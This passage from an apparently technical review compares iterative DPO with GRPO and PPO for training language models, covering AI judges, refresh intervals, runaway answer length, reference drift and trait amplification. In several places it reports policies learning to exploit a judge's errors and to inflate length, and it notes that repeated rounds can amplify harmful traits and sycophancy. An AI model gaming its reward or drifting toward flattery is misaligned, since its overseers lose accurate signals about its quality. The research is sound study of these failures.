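The online policy differed from the offline one in both its answers and its labeller. To see how much the labeller mattered, Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization run with smaller labellers. The table shows how often Gemini Pro, another Google model, preferred the online policy's summaries.

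| Judge during training | Against starting model (%) | Against offline DPO (%) | Against RLAIF (%) | Against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 82.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

Human raters scored the policy trained on fresh answers with the smallest judge about the same as offline DPO on human labels, at 3.41 and 3.46. Most of the advantage in the first table therefore came from the stronger judge. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma et al. (2024) similarly attribute the gains of reinforcement learning from AI feedback almost entirely to the common practice of using a stronger model as the judge than as the source of fine-tuning examples. When GPT-4 wrote the examples, supervised fine-tuning alone beat the existing pipelines.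 A developer with access to a strong judge should therefore check whether fine-tuning on its answers works as well as training on its judgments.

Guo and colleagues also ran the same online loop with the trained reward model from RLAIF as the labeller. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the one trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. They take this as evidence that a language model is a better online labeller than a reward model. However, the reward model was frozen, and the judge supplied far more labels. Online DPO overtook offline DPO only after 4,000 steps, by which time the judge had compared about half a million fresh pairs. The result shows that direct labels from a good judge are better than labels from a frozen reward model trained to imitate it when the judge's labels are very easy to obtain.

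Reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. Lee et al. (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took rewards straight from a prompted model and got better results than by first training a reward model on its labels. He et al. found that an AI judge's scores agreed with people more often than its choices between two answers did. Training on these scores with their method also beat online AI feedback in evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo.

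A prompted judge is also easy to redirect. For the helpfulness task, Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer answers that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". Average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. The human quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, though even the shortest answers scored slightly higher than the starting model's 3.19.

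### The policy as its own judge

Although a judge of the policy's own size may give only modest gains, Yuan and colleagues let the policy judge itself in the hope that its judging would improve along with its answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and on the 1,630 grading examples. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed the preference pair. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs, and the second used 6,942.

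| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Agreement with human rankings (%) | Average length (characters or tokens not stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and these figures predate AlpacaEval's correction for length. A small human evaluation also favored the final model over one fine-tuned without grading examples. The raters, who were the researchers themselves, preferred the final model on 66% of fifty prompts and the other on 18%.

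The judge improved much less than the policy. Before it saw any grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The grading examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered by agreement with those rankings, added 13.6 points. Two rounds of self-training added three more. Most of the model's skill as a judge therefore came from human preferences, and the rest of the loop used that skill. The judge was also sensitive to its instructions. With a different five-point scale, its agreement before the grading examples was only 26.6%.

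Training also relied on other models. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared saved versions of the policy to determine when to stop, and another version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts. The policy improved little at mathematics and reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of such problems in the initial data. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge individual reasoning steps, and the model improved at both mathematics and judging over successive versions.

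Smaller models are worse at judging their own answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, used the same grading method with Mistral-7B on about 60,000 prompts and found that roughly 80% of the answers received a 4 out of 5. Two answers with the same grade can't form a preference pair, so most of the grades were useless for DPO.

Their solution doesn't use a judge. They ask the policy for a "top-notch" answer that deserves 10 out of 10, then for one that deserves a lower score, and label the first as chosen. The lower score rises from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, which makes the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart. The best model reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2. However, the method started from a policy that had already gone through preference training. Its theoretical justification also assumes most of what it needs to prove,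 namely that the model's interpretation of a score is centred on the answer's true quality.

Even a newer judge can give most samples the same grade. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded the reasoning that a policy wrote before solving programming problems, and it gave 573 of 600 samples the top score. The policy trained with this prompted judge solved 31.8% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, up from 29.5% for the starting model. A policy trained with a trained reward model that used the same grading criteria solved 36.0%. The experiment used reinforcement learning, but identical scores are just as uninformative for DPO.

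Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of why repeated rounds can succeed where one fails. In their version, the policy does not grade answers in words. The reward is the log-probability that the policy gives to an answer, and the current policy serves as the reference model in each round. They measure the policy's lack of confidence by

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

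where $y^*(x)$ is its most likely answer. If $\kappa$ is about as large as the number of samples, one round can fail to make the policy confident in any answer, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Over several rounds, the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially.

This guarantee is about the policy's confidence and does not ensure that its answers are correct. The DPO derivation implies that each round raises the policy's probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them, so with β = 1 each round squares them before rescaling. If a policy then gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.96 after three. The process works when the model's most probable answer is usually a good one, but the theorem does not establish when that is the case.

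### A reward model under another name

Whether these loops do without a reward model depends partly on whether a prompted judge counts as one. Lambert's RLHF textbook covers prompted judges under the heading "Generative Reward Modeling", which fairly describes their role. A prompted judge takes a prompt and some answers and returns a preference. It can label any number of new answers, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

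An ordinary reward model learns its preferences from comparisons the developer collected for that purpose, whereas a prompted judge relies on its instructions and its general training, which for most chat models already included preference data. Online AI feedback therefore uses a learned judge, but not one trained for the task. The policy that Yuan and colleagues trained is closer to an ordinary reward model, because its training included grading examples. Human labels used directly in DPO and fixed answer checkers involve no learned judge.

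Training the judge for the task can matter a great deal. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a prompted judge of its own research plans produced 39% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories for a different expert, Claude Opus 4.1, and the figure was 8%. Within a few hundred training steps, both policies had learned to raise the judge's scores at the expense of the expert's. Rewriting the judge's instructions based on the expert's comments raised Qwen's figure to 35% but did not improve Haiku beyond its starting point.

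Fine-tuning the judge worked much better. The researchers repeatedly collected the expert's assessments of the policy's newest answers and trained the judge to reproduce them. For Haiku, this gave the full improvement with a tenth of the expert labels that direct training had used. For Qwen, the full improvement took about a third of the labels, and 80% of it took a twentieth. When the researchers trained Qwen's judge on the expert's numerical scores without the written comments, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update.

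## How often to refresh, and whether DPO keeps up with reinforcement learning

Many of the experiments so far changed the labeller, the answers and the training method together. To measure how much performance is lost by using DPO itself, a researcher has to keep the same reward model or answer checker and vary only how scores are turned into updates and how often fresh answers arrive. The most careful experiment of this kind, which used a scorer throughout, found little difference between refreshed DPO and reinforcement learning.

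### GRPO

The usual rival to DPO is now group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1. It is a simplified form of PPO. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict how well an answer should score, and GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt. The policy writes $G$ answers, a scorer gives them rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

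$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When all eight answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

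GRPO sometimes trains on answers written by a slightly older copy of the policy. It then weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its old one and clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction stop contributing to the gradient.

### The synchronization interval

The simplest measure of refresh rate is the synchronization interval $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the model copy that generates answers. Training is online when $s = 1$, because every step uses answers from the current policy, and offline when the copy never changes, which makes $s$ infinite. The three-round recipe in *RLHF Workflow* has an $s$ of roughly 310, the number of updates in one round. The interval is only a rough measure of how stale the answers are, since a policy drifts further in 100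 large steps than in 100 small ones.

### The same scorer with different update rules

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$ for DPO and compared the results with online GRPO. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on two kinds of task.

The mathematics experiments used problems from the NuminaMath collection and an answer checker, Math-Verify. DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect answer, picked at random. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three tests.

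| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model, scored the answers. DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, while GRPO used the scores themselves. Two GPT-4 models judged the finished policies on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard.

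| Training | $s$ | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The published version has the headings of the middle two columns the wrong way round, to judge by its error bars and by a later table that repeats some of the figures. The order here is the corrected one. The mistake also affects the published average gain of online over offline DPO on AlpacaEval, but only slightly: it should be 57.6%, not 56.6%.)

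Refreshing the answers clearly helped. Offline DPO had the same labellers as the other runs, but all its answers came from the starting model. Its improvement on Math500 was 56% of online DPO's. On AlpacaEval, its improvement was 46% of online DPO's with the older judge and 24% with GPT-4o.

The refresh rate mattered much less. On Math500, the four refreshed policies scored within 1.7 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of more than a point. In chat, refreshing every ten steps did about as well as refreshing at every step on three of the four measures. But even $s = 100$ refreshes more often than classic refresh rounds do. Lanchantin and colleagues tested nothing between $s = 100$ and $s = \infty$, so their results do not show whether three or four large rounds would have done as well.

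DPO also kept up with GRPO. In chat, it was ahead on three of four measures, by up to 7.9 points, and behind by 3.9 points on the fourth. I would not read much into DPO's lead, because the error bars leave out variation between training runs and the two methods had different KL settings.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the need for GRPO, but it didn't test whether training can work without a scorer. Every chat policy learned from a trained reward model, and every mathematics policy learned from a checker that had the right answers. Lanchantin and colleagues also used the reward model to choose which chat checkpoint to test. These results don't give developers a reason to drop the reward model.

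### Why the two methods came out so close

In the online mathematics runs, there is a simple reason for the similar scores: the two updates are almost the same. Lanchantin and colleagues reset DPO's reference model there whenever they updated the generating copy. At $s = 1$, the policy and the reference are thus identical at the start of every step, both implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The DPO gradient becomes

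$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

Now suppose that a fraction $p$ of $G$ answers to a prompt is correct. Lanchantin and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation in GRPO, so a correct answer has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one $-p$. With $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over correct and over wrong answers, the GRPO gradient, without its small KL penalty, is

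$$-G\,p(1-p)\,\big[\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big].$$

A randomly chosen DPO pair gives $-\frac{\beta}{2}[\bar g_+ - \bar g_-]$ on average, so DPO and GRPO push in the same direction for any one prompt. But GRPO gives the most weight to prompts the policy solves half the time, while DPO weights all prompts with mixed results equally. DPO's estimate is also noisier because it uses two answers instead of the whole group.

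Lanchantin and colleagues tried two versions of DPO, one that averages the loss over every pairing of a correct with an incorrect answer and one that adds the GRPO loss. Neither made a substantial difference. This is evidence against the concern raised by He and colleagues that DPO wastes information by reducing a batch of scores to one pair. The evidence applies only to checkers that score every answer 0 or 1.

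The algebra does not cover the chat runs, where the reference stayed fixed and the scores varied continuously. It also does not cover $s = 100$, where the policy moves away from its reference between updates and the weights on the pairs change, so the good result there is more surprising.

### Length, entropy and sudden divergence

DPO often diverged suddenly in these runs, and the most useful remedy was to raise ε, a small constant in the standard optimizer, Adam. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of its recent size plus ε. If ε is tiny, Adam takes steps of nearly constant size even when the gradient is almost zero and mostly noise. Raising ε reduced the collapses but slowed learning, which a higher learning rate could offset. The mathematics runs used an ε of 10⁻⁴ and the chat runs 10⁻⁸. Refreshing every 100 steps worked well for mathematics but was too unstable for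 chat with these settings. It would also have meant going through the 1,000 prompts about three times between refreshes.

In chat, answers grew longer during refreshed training because Athene-RM-8B tends to score long answers higher. The team did not remove this bias, but divided the reward by length when choosing checkpoints. In mathematics, answers could instead become very short, and accuracy on held-out problems then fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so a policy could at first gain reward by writing less.

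The length collapse happened when the reference model stayed fixed, which supports resetting the reference, at least with a reliable checker. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, found a similar effect with a related loss. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method averaged 46.6 when they reset the reference every 160 updates and 33.0 when they never reset it.

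The entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities fell sharply in all the refreshed mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO, but less in chat. A penalty for low entropy did not reliably prevent the decline. Adding the log-likelihood term from Llama 3's DPO loss did not help either, apparently because the chosen answers were losing little probability without it. Fresh answers may therefore reduce that loss of probability, a weakness of offline DPO that Meta added the term to correct.

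Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO with both labellers, using the checker for mathematics and the reward model for chat. Training on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on both at once raised it to 57.3. Joint training also scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, slightly above the 62.8 from chat alone. When they trained on one task after the other, the order mattered. Mathematics followed by chat gave the best AlpacaEval score, 78.8, but left Math500 at 33.3. DPO can evidently combine labels from different sources in one run if each kind of prompt has a suitable labeller.

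### The earlier case for PPO

Comparisons from 2024 had mostly favoured reinforcement learning. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Shusheng Xu, Fu and colleagues) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues) both found that PPO outperformed DPO. But these papers mainly compared offline DPO with a version of PPO that generated new answers throughout training and scored them with a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that these two advantages, which are separate from PPO's update rule, explain much of the gap. The results also make Meta's preference for DPO over PPO in Llama 3 less odd than it seemed at the time.

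Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, had already questioned whether PPO's machinery was necessary. They started from the formula behind DPO but kept the numerical scores. For two answers $y$ and $y'$, their method minimizes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2,$$

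where $\pi_t$ is the policy from the previous round and $1/\eta$ plays the part of β. The first bracket, divided by η, is the difference between two implicit rewards. DPO only tries to make that difference larger, whereas REBEL tries to make it equal the difference in scores. A pair scored 9 and 8 therefore has a target of 1, and a pair scored 9 and 2 a target of 7. On summarization, REBEL beat both PPO and offline DPO, without a critic or clipping. It cannot run without a scorer at all, because the scores appear in its loss.

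### How much staleness each method tolerates

Refreshing at every step wastes computing time when answers vary in length, because training can't continue until the longest answer in the batch is finished. Lambert adds that longer intervals would make it easier to spread a training run over several data centres. A method that can learn from older answers therefore has a practical advantage, and early results suggested that DPO could do this well. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated new answers while the policy trained on earlier ones. They found that online DPO was the most robust to stale data of the algorithms they tested.

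Plain GRPO can collapse when refreshes are too infrequent for the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models on mathematics with different refresh intervals $s$ and learning rates $\eta$. In the main experiment, training remained stable when $s\eta$ was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more, so doubling the interval requires roughly halving the learning rate. Runs that collapsed did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, regardless of the interval. A run can therefore improve for hundreds of updates before it collapses.

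Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics run with $s = 100$ used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so its $s\eta$ was 10⁻⁴, about thirty times the level at which Song and colleagues' GRPO runs collapsed. The models and batches differed, and the larger ε made DPO's steps smaller than the learning rate implies, so this ratio is not a fair measure of DPO's advantage. It would still make sense for DPO to be more robust, because within an interval it gives a pair less weight as the pair's margin grows. GRPO computes an answer's advantage once, when the answer arrives, and only clipping stops it from continuing to lower a bad answer's probability long after the policy has become unlikely to produce it.

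In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced GRPO's failures to this kind of repeated punishment. When the interval is long, the usual clipping discards much of the useful signal, while looser clipping lets the policy improve quickly before it collapses. The damage comes mainly from GRPO adjusting the tokens that follow one the policy has nearly ruled out, even though the policy would hardly ever reach them. Tian and colleagues loosened the clipping but ignored any below-average answer containing a token that had become 10,000 times less likely since sampling.

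They compared this version, μ-GRPO, with plain GRPO over 4,096 updates. The accuracies are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the hours are for four H200 GPUs.

| Model | GRPO, 1,024 refreshes | GRPO, 4 refreshes | μ-GRPO, 4 refreshes | Hours, GRPO with 1,024 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
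| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

Four refreshes were enough for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3-Base-8B, which also had the largest time saving: a developer would lose two points of accuracy but save more than half the hours. Tian and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with μ-GRPO on answers from the starting model only, and it reached 45.7, compared with 48.0 with four refreshes. Reinforcement learning can therefore run in a few large rounds, much as iterative DPO does.

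Other researchers have gone further and built stale-data methods on the algebra of DPO. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, take the model that generated the answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}$, as the reference and minimize

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big]\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}.$$

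DPO cancels the term $\beta \log Z(x)$. Ritter and colleagues instead estimate it from the group of answers as $\hat V$, which lets them train on each answer separately. Their method beat importance-weighted GRPO on three sets of contest problems. On programming tasks, it ran for about 400 updates between synchronizations and matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, using about a third as many generated answers.

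Zhang and Zhang use another form of the same fact, that at the optimum the reward minus the implicit reward is equal for every answer to a prompt. They penalize differences in that quantity within a group of answers. Their method kept its accuracy as they raised the refresh interval from 8 to 128 updates, while GRPO's accuracy fell. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's weakness on old data to its probability ratios, which become so uneven that a few answers dominate each update.

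So DPO is not the only method that tolerates stale data. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses another loss and reports better results and faster training than online DPO. Like DPO, these newer methods set a target for the policy's log-probabilities that remains valid regardless of where the answers came from. But they need a numerical reward for each answer, so they depend more on a scorer than DPO does.

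### Reasoning and agents

Lanchantin and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so their results leave open whether DPO keeps up in reasoning models, which can write many times more, or in agents, which take long sequences of actions. Direct comparisons from 2026 are scarce and small. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write plans for a separate agent to carry out. The agent succeeded on 21% of validation tasks when the planner was trained with DPO, and on 18% when it was trained with GRPO. The paper suggests that pairwise comparison suits choosing between plans, but the difference is too small to support a general conclusion.

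GRPO in its usual form is weak on long tasks because a single reward for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) gives this as a reason to use iterative DPO on individual steps, which it also describes as easier to control. But the benefit there comes from labelling the steps. Reinforcement learning can use step labels too, and DPO on whole answers has the same weakness as GRPO.

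Waiting is also a bigger problem when training agents. GRPO cannot compute an advantage until the whole group has finished, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this delay makes the data staler. DPO has fewer answers to wait for when it samples only two per prompt, but if it picks the best and worst of eight, it also has to wait for all eight.

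So far, the evidence that DPO matches reinforcement learning comes mostly from short answers and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, while many developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning.

### What each method costs

The table shows where DPO saves computation, using a rough count for eight answers, with DPO training only on the best and worst. One pass of an answer through a network counts as one unit and a training pass as three, assuming that all the networks are the same size.

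| | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Scoring them with a reward model | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reference model | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Training the policy | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Running and training the critic | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 24 | 48 | 80 |

DPO uses half as many arithmetic operations as GRPO and less than a third as many as PPO. The time saved is proportionally smaller, because a model generates text one token at a time, which takes far longer than a single pass over finished text.

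PPO needs more memory than DPO or GRPO. As Gao and colleagues note, it has to hold the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model at once. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), removing the critic saves about half the memory. DPO and GRPO need the same networks as each other, but DPO needs less working memory because it processes fewer answers per training step.

Lengthening the interval can save more time than changing the algorithm. Tian and colleagues also ran generation and training in parallel on separate GPUs. With answers at most four updates old, the training GPUs spent 24.2% of their time waiting. With μ-GRPO and a limit of 1,024 updates, they waited 0.6% of the time, and the run took 17.4 hours instead of 22.3, with nearly the same accuracy. DPO can save time in the same way, since all the answers for an interval can be generated and scored in parallel. Neither a longer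 interval nor a switch to DPO reduces the compute needed for scoring, which stays at eight units in every column unless a checker that uses less compute can replace the reward model.

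## How repeated rounds go wrong

In iterative DPO, each round trains on answers generated by an earlier round's policy. This gives the policy feedback on its current mistakes, but it also lets a small fault in one round grow in the next. Dropping the explicit reward model might fix a fault that starts with the labeller, but changing the labeller may have no effect on a fault that starts elsewhere in the loop.

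### Answers that keep growing

Suppose a reward model's score includes a small bonus for every extra token. One round of DPO then makes the policy's answers somewhat longer. If the developer resets the reference model to the updated policy, the next round adds the same bonus again. T rounds with resets amount to one round with T times the reward, and therefore T times the length bonus.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO with resets on OpenChat-3.5, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, using a 34-billion-parameter reward model to label the new answers. The average length of the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 rose from about 1,400 characters to 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Much of the extra text was repetition or needlessly complicated reasoning.

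Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + c\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $c$ is 0.02. At the start of a round, an ordinary DPO pair has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. With the extra term, the weight falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns little from wins that length alone could explain. At the optimum, its implicit reward is the labeller's reward minus 0.02 per token. Liu and colleagues left the term out of the first round, after which the answers were about as long as those of leading models.

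| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first round's pairs | 29.6 | 30.4 | – | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length term | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

(The paper's text puts the length-controlled win rate of the third row at 12%, apparently confusing it with the 12-point gap between the two win rates.)

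The length term works as intended, and the policy also scores better on three of the four quality measures. On Arena-Hard, however, one round still beat three, with or without the term, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. A fixed penalty per token is crude because some responses, such as proofs, need more words than others. Liu and colleagues suggest training a reward model to detect verbosity itself.

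Doing without a reward model would not stop answers from growing longer. They also grew longer when the Llama 2 model graded its own answers, and DICE needed a length penalty to keep its implicit reward from favouring long ones. An answer checker does not favour long answers, but policies trained with one can drift toward very short ones.

### Errors that pass into the reference model

When the current policy becomes the new reference, every implicit reward returns to zero, and the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its original starting point. Any bad behavior learned in the last round becomes part of the baseline, and DPO removes it only if a new preference pair happens to penalize it.

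Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, followed this over three rounds with Llama-3.2-3B and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. A reward model scored the policy's new answers, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of the pairs to imitate labelling mistakes. They then compared three choices of reference model. The first is the previous policy, as usual. The second is the plain average of the weights of all policies so far, including the starting model. The third is a weighted average,

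$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights of the policy after round $t$. The coefficients $\alpha_t$ add up to one, and a short training run sets them so that the merged model finds chosen answers more probable than rejected ones. An entropy bonus keeps the run from putting all the weight on one policy.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's. The last column uses prompts from UltraFeedback, which was not used in training.

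| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Plain average | 56.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Weighted average | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

When each round used the previous policy as its reference, performance fell in the third round. The drop on the training domain was 1.8 points, which is close to the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts. But on UltraFeedback the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which erased almost all of the gain over the starting model.

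The explanation that labelling mistakes caused the decline is less certain than the result itself. Ordinary iterative DPO with correct labels was still improving in its third round, when it reached 63.9%, which supports the explanation. But the weighted average reached 70.8% with the same correct labels, so averaging must do more than limit the effect of mistakes. Including the starting model in the average is a partial return to a fixed reference. Fu and Xue did not test a fixed reference, which would have been the simplest remedy and needs no merging.

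The reference drifts in this way regardless of what supplies the labels, so removing the reward model does not fix the problem. The problem gets worse if the policy's implicit reward supplies the labels, because a flaw in the policy then affects both the reference and the labels. Resetting the reference is less risky when the labeller makes few mistakes. In mathematics, where a checker labelled the answers, resetting the reference worked better than keeping it fixed.

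### Traits that grow from one round to the next

A trait can spread through the loop even if nobody judges the answers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), where "idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical and gushing tone, misanthropy or a readiness to give harmful advice, then trained each generation on the previous generation's output.

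In the DPO experiments, the latest policy generated the chosen answers and the original model, without the trait, generated the rejected ones. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version of a chatbot. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and counted the trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above its initial level.

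| Training in each cycle | Did the trait grow? |
|---|---|
| DPO, continuing from the last policy | Reliably, across a wide range of settings |
| DPO, restarting from the original model | Only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and not after the second cycle |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, restarting | Rarely, and a new random seed usually removed the effect |
| Supervised fine-tuning on documents, restarting | In 12 of 270 runs |

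The algebra of DPO shows why the trait grows. If the chosen answers come from $\pi_t$, the rejected ones from $\pi_0$, and $\pi_t$ is also the reference, then perfect training gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

With β = 0.1, each cycle multiplies every difference from the original model by 11, including differences unrelated to quality. Restarting from $\pi_0$, with $\pi_0$ as the reference, lowers the factor only to 10. If training reached the optimum, the trait would therefore grow almost as fast after a restart. Restarting must help because real runs stop far short of the optimum. A short run can move only a limited distance from the original model, but these movements add up when each run continues from the last. This would also explain the one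 exception, since a constant learning rate and more data let each run move further.

Amplifying a trait through supervised fine-tuning usually ruined the model, and the superstitious model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis. With DPO, the answers stayed fairly coherent as the trait grew, although the sentences became very short. This makes DPO more worrying, because a developer could miss the change. The experiments used small datasets and only twelve test questions per trait, so the exact scores matter less than the difference between continuing training and restarting it.

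Restarting from the pretrained model should have given Llama 3 some of this protection, which *RLHF Workflow* gave up to save time.

The trait grew in these experiments without a reward model, so removing one does not prevent the growth. A labeller that reads the answers could stop the growth by rejecting those that show the trait, or speed it up by preferring them. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate for faster growth, because users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them.

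### A reward model that goes out of date

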